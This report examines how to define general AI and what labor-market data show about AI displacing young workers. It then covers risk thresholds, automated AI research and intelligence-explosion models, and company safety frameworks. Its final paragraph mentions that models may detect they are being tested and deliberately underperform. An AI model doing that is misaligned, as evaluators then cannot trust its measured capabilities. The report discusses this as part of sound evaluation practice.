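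Customers may want a person to do some work even when AI could do it equally well. *What will be scarce?* calls such work the relational sector, which includes teaching, nursing and therapy as well as the arts. Imas, the paper's author, expects people to spend more of their income on these services as they get richer, so labor's share of income may fall but will not reach zero. In an experiment with art prints, being the only copy raised the value of human-made work by 44 percent and AI-made work by 21 percent.

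People may be especially reluctant to use AI for emotional support. In the survey *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), 44 percent of respondents were unwilling to pay anything for AI mental health and emotional support, the largest share for any service in the survey. Some of them may not have needed the service. Restrepo doubts that such reluctance would last if an AI therapist knew each patient perfectly and was always available.

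In theory, even a mild preference for human work could keep labor's share of income high. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) describes consumers who get up to ten units of satisfaction from machine-made goods and at most one from human services. As machine-made goods become abundant, each additional one adds almost no satisfaction, and labor's share rises toward 100 percent.

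Forethought, a research group, still expects the labor share to fall toward zero, because machines will also supply new things that people want. People now spend money on cars and smartphones, which did not exist in the year 1000. An economist in Mongolia at that time might have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and spend nearly everything on singers. Human services also take up customers' time, and as other entertainment improves, customers give up more to use them.

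History supports this for products, but new products have so far needed workers somewhere in their supply chains, so history is weaker evidence about a world where products need no workers. Demand for human contact will probably slow the fall in the labor share. The size of this effect depends on how much people would pay to keep a human involved, and Imas told Patel that economists lack the data to estimate that across jobs.

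### Limits on compute, data and checking

AI that can do every task could still do very little of the work. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second. If AI needed as many, the world's computing capacity of about 10²² operations per second could run only 10,000 to a million artificial workers, too few to have much effect on the labor share. Bara estimates that current language models need 10¹³ operations per second or less, which would allow at least a billion. AI that meets the same definition of AGI could therefore add very little to the workforce or a great deal.

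A lack of data could also limit automation. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models AI that improves at a task by learning from records of it. If tasks are complements, the economy moves toward full automation, but each halving of the share of tasks left to people takes longer than the one before. People keep these tasks because hiring them is cheaper than using AI that has little data, even where AI could do the work. Their wages eventually stop growing, even though automation slows.

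Catalini and colleagues reply to Restrepo that people will still have to check AI's work, and that growth without enough checking would be partly illusory. If only people can do that checking, AI cannot yet do every task, so they are objecting to Restrepo's premise rather than to the mathematics.

### "Every task" and "most tasks"

A definition that requires AI to do 100 percent of tasks identifies the point at which no human bottleneck remains. At 99 percent, people could still be a bottleneck, depending on whether the last 1 percent of tasks is essential, which the coverage figure doesn't measure. If those tasks are essential, the people who do them could earn a large part of national income. If they are supplementary, the economy can grow without those people, and their pay is capped by what AI would cost.

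For that reason, "every task" has to include physical work and every stage of production. Trammell told Patel that every product's supply chain still uses human labor. Even for computers and electronics made in the United States, capital receives only about half of the value, counting suppliers. AI that did all office work would leave Bara's physical workers with half of national income.

AI would meet the 100 percent definition too late for it to serve as a warning about wages. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages can collapse after AI takes over little more than half of the remaining human work. A definition based on "most tasks" is closer to that threshold, but investment can raise or lower the threshold.

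If a definition also requires AI to be cheaper than people, as the one in the AI Impacts surveys does, it needs to state which wages to use. In Restrepo's model, wages adjust until people cost no more than AI at the tasks they keep. AI might then never be cheaper than people at every task, however capable it became. Comparing AI's cost with wages from a fixed year before AGI would avoid this problem.

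## Checking the predictions against labor-market data

AI cannot yet do every task, so economists can use current labor-market data to test only the predictions about what happens when AI can do some tasks. To tell whether AI is already displacing workers, they have to estimate what would have happened without it. They do this by comparing workers in exposed occupations with workers in less exposed ones, or firms that adopted AI with firms that did not.

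### Designing the test

The usual method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the exposed group. The researcher has to choose an exposure measure, a comparison group, an outcome and a start date, and each choice can change the result.

The main American study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for firms with more than 26 million US workers. Its main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and includes 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. The study ranks occupations by Eloundou and colleagues' exposure ratings and divides them into fifths. Some calculations use firms with records back to 2018.

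| Workers | Comparison | Start date | Result by June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ages | Most exposed fifth with the whole sample | November 2022 | Employment grew 4%, against 6% overall |
| Ages 22–25 | Two most exposed fifths with the other three | November 2022 | Employment 19% lower than if it had kept pace |
| Ages 22–25 | Most exposed fifth with the least exposed | November 2022 | 18 points less growth |
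| Ages 22–25 | Most exposed fifth with the least exposed | Mid-2020 | About 30 points less growth |
| Ages 22–25 | Same, adjusted for education | November 2022 | 9 points less growth |

Someone who tried every combination and published only one could report almost anything from a slight slowdown to a collapse. Writing the choices down before looking at the results prevents this. Even careful researchers change their measures. Earlier versions of the ADP study gave main estimates of a 13 and then a 16 percent shortfall, from a regression that adjusted for shocks to each firm. The 2026 version's main estimate, 19 percent, uses a simpler measure, so the three numbers do not form a trend. By the current measure, the shortfall grew from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent in June 2026.

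The exposure measure should come from before most of the period under study, as the 2023 ratings do, because data on how people use AI in 2025 or 2026 may partly reflect earlier changes in employment. But testing a claim about displacement also requires a measure that separates automation from augmentation. The 2023 ratings don't, so it makes sense to run the test with both the ratings and the usage data.

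The comparison group can make job losses look larger than they are. If a young person who would have become a programmer becomes an electrician instead, employment falls in the exposed group and rises in the comparison group, so the gap between the two groups counts that person twice.

### Young workers in the United States

Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11 percent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew about 10 percent in the other three fifths. Employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no comparable gap among experienced workers and no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

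These findings are compatible because the affected group is small. In the sample, 57 percent of young workers were in the two most exposed fifths, so the missing jobs equal about 12 percent of young people's employment in 2022 (0.57 × 0.21). Workers aged 22 to 25 are less than a tenth of the sample, so even if AI caused the entire gap, it would amount to little more than 1 percent of all jobs in these firms.

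The gap is largest where people use Claude to automate tasks. Brynjolfsson and colleagues jointly estimated how employment growth varied with three measures of Claude use. A one standard deviation increase in automation was associated with employment growth about 10 percent lower at ages 22 to 25, 4 percent lower at 26 to 30, and less than 1 percent lower above 40. Augmentation had no clear relationship with young people's employment and was associated with slightly faster growth among workers over 40. This fits the task model, although occupations where people use AI to automate tasks may also differ in other ways.

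Other American evidence points in the same direction. In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2025) used résumés and job postings covering 62 million workers at 285,000 firms. They counted a firm as an AI adopter if it had advertised for staff to integrate AI into the business, and found that adopters hired fewer people into junior roles. Massenkoff and McCrory, using observed exposure, found no significant difference in unemployment between exposed and unexposed workers. According to Digital Applied (2026), they did find that young people were 14 percent less likely to get jobs in exposed occupations, but the result was only marginally significant.

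The size of the gap in the ADP data may not hold for the whole country, because the sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the comparison of the most and least exposed fifths for 2022 to 2024 using the American Community Survey, a government survey. The gap for young workers was 2.2 points, compared with 13.2 in the ADP data. The two sources show similar gaps, of 21 and 23 points, in professional, information and financial services. They differ on education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young people's employment growing faster in the most exposed jobs. Revisions to the survey's weights explain part of the difference. The safest conclusion is that young people have lost ground in exposed office jobs, but the size of the loss across the whole economy is uncertain.

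### Evidence from other countries

The strongest evidence against an effect comes from Denmark. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, linked surveys on chatbot use to official records of earnings and hours. An earlier version, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, describes surveys of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, conducted in late 2023 and 2024. Most employers encouraged chatbot use, yet the effect on earnings and hours was close to zero. The estimates rule out effects larger than 2 percent after two years. The result also held for heavy users, workplaces that had invested substantially in AI, and early-career jobs.

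The Danish and American results differ partly because the studies measure different things. If a fall in junior hiring removed 1 percent of jobs, the Danish study couldn't rule it out, because its limit is 2 percent. Comparing the earnings of a firm's workers also leaves out people the firm never hired. But the Danish result for early-career jobs is harder to reconcile with the American gap, which was already large in the ADP data by 2024. Chatbots may have had less effect on young Danes, or something besides AI may have widened the gap in America.

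France looks more like the United States. In *Generative AI*, a study from the Banque de France and the business school HEC Paris, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues examined hires and departures between January 2019 and March 2026. The study covered more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). A language model rated how well AI could do the tasks in these occupations, taking into account the need for physical presence and human contact.

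Among people aged 21 to 29, hires on permanent contracts fell 28.3 percent in the most exposed occupations after November 2022 and 7.5 percent in the least exposed. The gap shrinks with age. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the decline in the most exposed occupations at about 75,000 hires a year. It also reports that young people's departures from permanent jobs fell 23 percent in the most exposed occupations and 6 percent in the least exposed.

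A hiring gap of 21 points can therefore mean a much smaller gap in employment. Suppose an exposed occupation used to hire 100 young people a year and lose 100. If both numbers fell as they did in France, it would hire 72 and lose 77, so it would shrink by 5 people a year. A less exposed occupation of the same size would shrink by between 1 and 2. This is consistent with the Banque de France's finding that total employment at firms that use AI intensively did not differ significantly from employment at other firms.

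A more skeptical November 2026 study by Canada's statistical agency found little evidence that AI is to blame for the decline in youth hiring (MoneySense, *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*). Youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). In *Les premiers signes d’un ajustement du marché du travail canadien à l’IA*, the Bank of Canada also sees little sign of a large effect, but it finds some hints that jobs in the most exposed occupations have become harder to find. In Sweden, Örebro University's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (2026) describes young people losing ground in exposed fields while older workers' employment rises. The Swedish study attributes the overall fall in job advertisements mainly to a weaker economy.

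### Rival explanations

The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. According to Fortune (2026), economists at Google blamed interest rates for the decline in young people's employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this and other explanations by adding controls when they compared workers aged 22 to 25 in the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI.

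| Control | Gap in employment growth | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 points | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points | 4.1 |
| Remote work | −15.2 points | 4.6 |
| Share of graduates in the occupation | −9.1 points | 5.3 |
| All three | −8.0 points | 5.7 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap. The occupations most sensitive to them, such as construction, tend to have low exposure to AI, and the gap kept growing after rates peaked. The sensitivity measure uses data from before 2020 and mainly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss some of the effect of interest rates on office work.

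The end of the pandemic hiring boom better explains part of the decline. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, then fell about 30. The first 13 points of that fall only reversed the boom, and that reversal was complete by November 2022. The other 17 points came afterward. Excluding computer occupations barely changes the gap, and excluding technology firms shrinks it only slightly, so a correction in technology hiring cannot account for it.

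Education is the most serious alternative explanation. Adjusting for it halves the gap, and what remains is only marginally significant. Exposed jobs employ more graduates, and the pandemic disrupted the schooling of the people now entering those jobs. But AI is good at textbook knowledge, so adjusting for education may also remove part of AI's effect. Among occupations with few graduates, too, employment of young people grew in the least exposed and fell in the most exposed, which a decline in the quality of graduates would not explain.

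Falling youth hiring in jobs with little exposure to AI suggests that something else is also hurting young people. In France, youth hiring in these jobs fell 7.5 percent. If the 75,000 missing hires are the whole decline in exposed occupations, about a quarter of them would have been lost even if hiring there had fallen only as much as in the least exposed occupations. In the United States, hiring and departures have fallen since 2022 in both exposed and unexposed jobs. This hurts new entrants most because they don't already have jobs.

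Firms can also hire less because fewer people leave and need replacing. Programmers are less likely to quit when other firms aren't hiring programmers. A hiring freeze started by AI could therefore look much like one started by a weak economy. The Danish study, which found no effect, is less vulnerable to this problem because it uses data on actual adoption within exposed occupations.

AI has more likely than not had some effect on hiring in exposed American office jobs, since the gap has kept widening and is concentrated in occupations where people use AI for automation. But none of these studies proves that AI caused the decline in young people's employment, and the evidence does not support attributing the full 19 percent to AI.

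### Which indicator moves first

Hiring should usually change before total employment does. Suppose a firm has 1,000 employees, 75 leave each year, and it normally replaces them all. If AI reduces the firm's need for staff and the firm replaces only 60, hiring falls 20 percent but employment falls 1.5 percent in the first year. Young people's employment responds faster than the total because a larger share of young workers are recent hires.

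The American data fit this order. Departures fell at least as much for young workers in the most exposed occupations as for those in the least exposed, so the gap came from hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also cite early, suggestive evidence from California unemployment claims that exposed graduates are losing jobs at a higher rate.

The timing of wage changes is harder to predict. In Imas and colleagues' example of minimal AGI, pay falls while everyone keeps their job. In Korinek and colleagues' model, whether pay or employment adjusts first depends on how easily employers can cut pay. So far, base pay in the ADP data, including starting pay for young hires, has changed little with exposure. The data exclude bonuses and shares, which make up much of the pay in some exposed jobs, so they could miss part of an adjustment. Wages would be most likely to move first in occupations with flexible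 pay, but Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect there either.

Changes in the tasks within jobs may come before all of these. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* found that Danish employers had added tasks such as overseeing AI and integrating it into their systems, while earnings and hours stayed the same. Tracking which tasks people do could therefore give the earliest warning, but it would not show whether anyone will lose work.

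Hiring is an early indicator of displacement, but it gives false alarms because it also falls in every recession. Total employment responds more slowly, but a decline in it is harder to dismiss. A claim of displacement is most convincing when hiring falls first in jobs exposed to AI and employment in those jobs falls later, without similar declines in other jobs.

### How large an effect the statistics can detect

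A study that finds nothing is informative only if it could have found something. As a rule of thumb, a study has an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect 2.8 times its standard error. Applying this to the estimates in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' paper gives the smallest gaps between the most and least exposed fifths that each source could reliably detect:

| Data | Workers | Smallest detectable gap |
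|---|---|---|
| ADP | Ages 22–25 | 10 points |
| ADP, adjusted for education | Ages 22–25 | 15 points |
| ADP | Ages 35–40 | 9 points |
| American Community Survey | Young workers | 5 points |
| American Community Survey, professional, information and financial services | Young workers | 20 points |

The survey's figures are too optimistic because they account for random sampling of respondents but not for random differences between occupations. The choice of weights alone also moves the gap from 2.2 to 4.7 points. The monthly Current Population Survey, the source of the US unemployment rate, is too small to track young workers in particular occupations.

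In the modest scenario, cognitive jobs fall 0.5 percent by 2030 and other jobs grow by about the same amount, so the gap in job growth between them is only about 1 percentage point. Given these limits, that gap would be too small to detect with present statistics. The gap is about 8 points in the substantial scenario, which might be just detectable, and about 35 points in the extreme scenario, which would be clearly detectable.

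### Why weak effects fit two explanations

AI's effects on total employment have been muted so far, according to the ECB's *AI and the US Labour Market*, despite growing evidence of harm to junior workers. Korinek and colleagues point out that this is consistent both with effects that stay small and with much larger effects that have barely begun. Almost all of the difference between their scenarios appears after 2027.

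Present data reveal little because the scenarios' inputs imply only small effects so far. In mid-2026, AI was used for 1.4 percent of all work. That use displaces 0.35 percent of human work under the modest scenario's values for automation and new tasks, and 1.3 percent under the extreme scenario's. Even the higher figure is below the 2 percent that the Danish study could rule out. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French treasury (DG Trésor), similarly concludes that studies cannot yet determine AI's total effect because firms' adoption is modest and too little time has passed.

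Firms expect more change. Genre and Parpais surveyed about 7,000 French firms in early 2026. Two thirds of those with at least 20 employees used generative AI, and firms overall expected it to reduce employment moderately over the next three years. These expectations are weak evidence because managers may overestimate how quickly a new tool will save labor.

Data on AI use could separate the two explanations before data on total employment do. If use grew at a constant rate from mid-2026, AI would be involved in about 3 percent of work by the end of 2028 in the modest scenario, 6 or 7 percent in the substantial one and 12 or 13 percent in the extreme one. Several labor-market indicators would add to this:

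| Indicator through 2028 | Effects staying small | Larger effects beginning |
|---|---|---|
| Age of affected workers | Gap stays among people under 30 | Gap appears among people in their thirties and forties |
| Departures from exposed jobs | Stay low or rise in all jobs | Layoffs rise faster than in other jobs |
| Youth hiring when the economy improves | Recovers in exposed jobs too | Recovers only in less exposed jobs |
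| Pay of new hires | Similar in exposed and other jobs | Falls behind in exposed jobs |

Age is the most useful of these because experienced workers hold most of the jobs. If AI displaced 10 or 20 percent of cognitive work, the effect could not be confined to people under 26. In the ADP data, employment of 35- to 40-year-olds grew equally fast in the most and least exposed occupations through June 2026. The summary *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson et al., 2026) announces a public dashboard that will update the main results every month, so anyone can follow this comparison.

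A forecaster who expects large displacement could predict now that, between November 2022 and December 2028, employment of 35- to 40-year-olds will grow at least 10 points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. The ADP data are precise enough to detect a gap of that size. A smaller gap would count against rapid displacement but would not rule out the substantial scenario, which produces a gap of only about 8 points by 2030.

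## Choosing a threshold for risk

Labor-market data come too late to warn of severe harm, because a model could help someone attack a power grid before any firm has cut a job because of it. A threshold for risk therefore has to depend on what AI can do, whether or not firms use it, but not necessarily on how many tasks it can do.

### Dangerous abilities and broad coverage

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release, citing a leap in hacking ability, and gave it only to selected organizations to secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, though its advantage in finding them was less clear. In June, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.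 Anthropic restricted this class of model even though it was far from general, as Fable 5 failed about five in six projects on the Remote Labor Index a month after its release.

Hacking is a very small share of human work. The United States has roughly 180,000 information security analysts among its 160 million workers. If AI went from doing none of their work to doing all of it, task coverage weighted by hours would rise by about a tenth of a percentage point.

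Anthropic also has two thresholds for biology, a lower one for help with known chemical or biological weapons and a higher one for help with new ones. Its *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) treats that model as having reached the lower threshold, which requires stricter safeguards against misuse. Neither threshold depends on a model's ability to do other work in the economy.

A rare ability can matter so much because the harm depends on a few people and a large amount of damage:

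added expected harm = number of people who would try × increase in their chance of success × damage per success.

If 500 people would attempt an attack that would kill 10,000 people, and AI raises each attacker's chance of success from 0.1 to 0.3 percent, expected deaths rise by 10,000. These numbers are invented, and real ones are hard to find. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* describes a similar exercise that starts with scenarios where the model could give an attacker meaningful help. The report calls the resulting harm estimates "highly uncertain", but Google uses them to decide which scenarios deserve the most attention.

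AI could also do a large share of human work without having dangerous abilities. In the earlier example with three occupations, AI could do the work that fills 52 percent of all working hours. Most of that work is record keeping, so automating it would seriously affect clerks but would not help anyone build a weapon.

Coverage and dangerous abilities often rise together, since a model that learns to write software also learns much of what hacking requires. A jump in coverage is a good reason to test for dangerous abilities, but it can't replace those tests. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate assessments for weapons, cybersecurity, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and the loss of control assessment includes the risks of AI doing AI research.

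### Why AI research is a special case

AI research is also a tiny share of human work. If 20,000 people in the United States did it and each earned ten times the average wage, they would earn about 0.1 percent of all US wages. But AI that could do their work might quickly learn to do everyone else's.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which AI systems that are good at AI research enlarge the research workforce, which then produces better and cheaper AI systems that enlarge it again. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewees disagreed about what would follow, and academics were more skeptical of explosive growth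 than researchers at the leading AI companies were.

In 2021, Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, proposed a threshold based on research. His term PASTA, for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", means AI that can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. He chose it partly to avoid arguments about general AI, since he thought something narrower would be enough to transform the world. He put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10 percent by 2036 and about 50 percent by 2060.

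Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, modeled the question in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). The model starts when AI can readily do 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and ends when it can do all of them. Progress depends on effective compute, the amount of computing used to train an AI multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Davidson's best guess was that the AI at the end would need about 10,000 times as much effective compute as the AI at the start. If effective compute grew tenfold every year, this increase would take four years. In the model, growth speeds up because AI takes over part of the work of improving chips and software.

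Davidson gave even odds that going from 20 to 100 percent would take less than three years, and a one in four chance that it would take less than one. If that is right, the period in which AI displaces many workers without being general could be short. Korinek and colleagues start from an estimate that AI already affected 14 percent of all tasks in mid-2026, equal to 22 percent of cognitive work. A task counts as affected even when a person still does it with AI's help, so the 22 percent figure doesn't mean that AI has reached Davidson's 20 percent starting point.

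### When research feeds on itself

Faster research leads to an explosion only if each round of improvement produces a larger one. Korinek and colleagues use a standard equation for the growth of ideas:

g = ν · R^λ · A^(φ−1).

Here *g* is the growth rate of the stock of ideas *A*, *R* is the amount of research, and ν is a constant. The exponent λ is below one if researchers duplicate each other's work, and φ is below one because ideas get harder to find as the stock grows. The ratio γ = λ/(1 − φ) is roughly the percentage by which the stock of ideas eventually rises when research rises permanently by 1 percent.

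Suppose AI does all the research on AI software, using a fixed number of chips, and let *A* be the amount of research it can do on those chips. *R* is then proportional to *A*, and the growth rate of *A* is proportional to A^(λ+φ−1). This rate rises over time if γ is above one and falls if γ is below one.

If γ is 0.35, one doubling of research leads to another 0.35 of a doubling, then 0.12, and the total levels off at about 1.5 doublings. If γ is 1.2, the first doubling leads to another 1.2 doublings, then 1.44, then 1.73, and the process speeds up until something outside the equation stops it.

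Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that researchers usually estimate γ by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the research behind it has grown. If software quality doubled four times while the number of researchers doubled three times, γ would be 4/3. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, and concludes that progress could accelerate even without new chips.

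This estimate could be too high because human researchers also got more computing power for their experiments. Suppose computing power also doubled three times, and that researchers and computing each account for half of the progress in software. Doubling the researchers alone would then produce only two thirds of a doubling in software, and the feedback loop would die out. Training a new model also takes time, no matter how many researchers there are. And if each step depends on the one before, a thousand AI researchers working at once can't do in a day what one does in a thousand days.

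Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives about a 50 percent chance that the software loop is enough to sustain acceleration by itself. It gives 65 percent for a loop in which AI improves chip technology and 80 percent for one in which AI helps produce more chips. The two chip loops need factories, so they would probably start more slowly.

### Two models with opposite results

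Korinek and colleagues find that research adds very little to growth by 2030, even in their extreme scenario. In their model, the share of GDP spent on research follows a fixed path, starting at 3.5 percent in 2024, so AI increases research only by increasing GDP. In the extreme scenario, GDP and research spending are both 32 percent higher in 2030 than they would be without AI. With γ at 0.35, that would eventually raise the stock of ideas by about 10 percent, but the increase takes decades, and the stock is only 0.6 percent higher by 2030.

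Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, get a very different result. They model several research sectors linked by two feedback loops. Progress in one sector makes research in the others more productive, and higher economic output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if together these loops outweigh diminishing returns. In their simulation, AI does all software research but only 5 percent of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years, so the model must stop applying before then.

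Suppose the software loop returns only two thirds of a doubling for each doubling of research, as in the example above, and the second loop adds another 0.4 because higher output pays for chips and research. The rough total is 1.07, just over the 1 needed, so the second loop makes up the shortfall. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* states the condition in terms of money: each dollar the economy spends on running AI must ultimately return more than a dollar of output.

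| Assumption | Korinek and colleagues | Davidson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| How AI increases research | Through a larger GDP | By doing research tasks, and through higher output |
| Effect of research on later automation | None; each scenario fixes the pace of AI | Automation and research reinforce each other |
| Main limit on research | Physical tasks, and ideas that get harder to find | Diminishing returns, which the loops can overcome |
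| Period | To the start of 2030 | Long enough for feedback to build up |
| Result | Ideas 0.6% higher by 2030 in the extreme scenario | Infinite growth within six years in one simulation |

Anton Korinek worked on both papers, and they don't contradict each other. Korinek and colleagues deliberately left out the feedback from research to automation, so their result isn't evidence against an explosion. They call their estimate of the research effect "likely a lower bound" and say that the cost savings they assume for each scenario already include any gains from self-improving AI. The explosive result assumes that AI can already do all software research, so it isn't a forecast.

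The second row of the table matters most. If better research lets AI do more tasks, AI would reach a threshold based on its share of tasks only after the research that raised that share. Davidson and colleagues also find that bottlenecks, which keep research slow in Korinek and colleagues' account, do not prevent an explosion if AI takes over new tasks fast enough.

Automated research might still not transform the economy by itself. Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production, so that machines can build more machines, would dramatically raise growth even without automated research. Automating research would speed up this change. A threshold for AI research is therefore useful as a warning about the pace of AI progress, but less useful for predicting when robots will do physical work such as building houses.

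### Evidence of a speed-up so far

AI already writes most of the code at some AI companies. According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*, AI wrote 25 percent of Google's new code in October 2024, 50 percent by fall 2025 and 75 percent by the time Google announced the figure, with human developers reviewing all of it. One complex code migration went six times faster than a year earlier.

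When AI speeds up coding, research as a whole speeds up much less. Suppose a research project is 40 percent coding, 40 percent waiting for experiments and 20 percent deciding what to try. If coding became ten times faster, the project would still take 64 percent of the original time, making it about 1.6 times as fast. The share of code that AI writes is therefore a poor measure for a threshold.

In its October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon, Google concludes that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and that people remain involved, though AI has automated some of the work. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) adds that about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and that Google's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate.

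Google's leaders have sounded more impressed. In the same month, co-founder Sergey Brin said the company was starting on the loop of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, according to 凤凰网's *布林称谷歌Gemini 4模型开始自助研发* (2026). The article also cites a report by the company Gladstone AI in which most of the researchers interviewed expected such self-improvement to begin within 3 to 12 months. In late November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He did not claim that the loop runs on its own, as Faisal (2026) notes in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*.

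These statements can all be true. AI may do a lot of useful research while overall progress stays on trend, because the next improvement is harder to find than the last. Kavukcuoglu was also speaking after three more Gemini 4 models had come out, and the effect may have grown since October. But the October report is better evidence on whether Google had crossed a threshold at that time, because it specifically examined whether progress was accelerating, while the interview gave an executive's opinion of products the company sells.

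The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects much more. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), published in November, reports that its forecasters all think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one lab. Google's finding doesn't refute this, since labs may differ, but a speed-up at one lab is weak support for such precise dates. Still, even a modest chance that they are right is a reason to have a threshold ready before 2027.

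### What companies and the EU have written down

The three leading AI companies have each published a safety framework with thresholds for AI research. The wordings in this table are slightly shortened from the 2025 versions. Companies revise these documents often, so the current wording may differ.

| Framework | Lower or earlier threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (May 2025) | AI can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | AI causes two years of progress, at the average 2018–2024 rate, in one year |
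| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | AI helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | A superhuman AI research scientist, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | AI use has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates | AI can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at a similar cost |

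Some of these thresholds are defined by whose research work AI can take over, and others by how much faster AI progress becomes. None depends on the share of human work that AI can do. OpenAI and Anthropic compare the speed of progress with that of specific years, which keeps the standard from rising as researchers get used to better tools. Google compares it with "historical rates" but doesn't specify the years.

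The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows significant generality and is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". It doesn't compare models with humans or require them to do a given percentage of tasks, so a model can be general-purpose in law while falling far short of any definition of general AI. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest treating a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, images or video.

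The Act's stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model has such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, about a month's work for 10,000 H100 chips at 40 percent of their maximum speed. The company can argue that its model should be exempt, and the Commission can add models below the threshold. Companies with models in this group must test for and reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft, and report serious incidents.

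Training compute is easy to calculate and is known before anyone uses the model, but it only loosely indicates danger. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two thirds every year, a model that took 10²⁵ operations to train could be matched two years later by one that took about 10²⁴, which would fall below the threshold. A specialized biology model could be below it from the start. Compute works best for deciding which models to test, with the results determining what happens next.

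### Criteria for a good threshold

A threshold for risk should be low enough to leave time to act before a model becomes dangerous. How low depends on how often models are tested and how long the response takes. If a company tests its models every three months and needs six more to put safeguards in place, it needs a warning nine months ahead. METR's time horizons have been doubling every 3.6 months, so nine months is two and a half doublings. If the dangerous ability grew at that rate, the threshold would have to be about a sixth of the dangerous level.

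Measures of past speed-up give warning too late. OpenAI's test would confirm a speed-up only after three months of progress at five times the 2024 rate, which equals 15 months of ordinary progress. Its alternative test, a superhuman research scientist, could be met sooner. Anthropic's policy allowed for a projected speed-up as well as an observed one, which gives more warning but relies on a forecast. Anthropic's entry-level researcher threshold is the better early trigger, because AI should reach that level before it can run a whole research program.

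An outsider should also be able to check whether AI has crossed the threshold. "Entry-level researcher" needs a list of tasks, a performance bar and a rule for how much help the AI may have, just as a definition of general AI does. Checking should include timing the work, not just asking researchers how much AI helps them. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them 19 percent slower. Today's tools are far better, but the trial is still a good reason not to rely on impressions.

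A test can also miss a real danger. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomized laboratory trial of 153 novices, in which AI made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. If the trial had two equal groups and 10 percent of the people without AI succeeded, it could reliably detect only an increase to about 24 percent or more. A smaller increase could still matter if the potential damage were large enough. Models may also detect that they are being tested and deliberately do worse, which Google considers when assessing biological and chemical risks.

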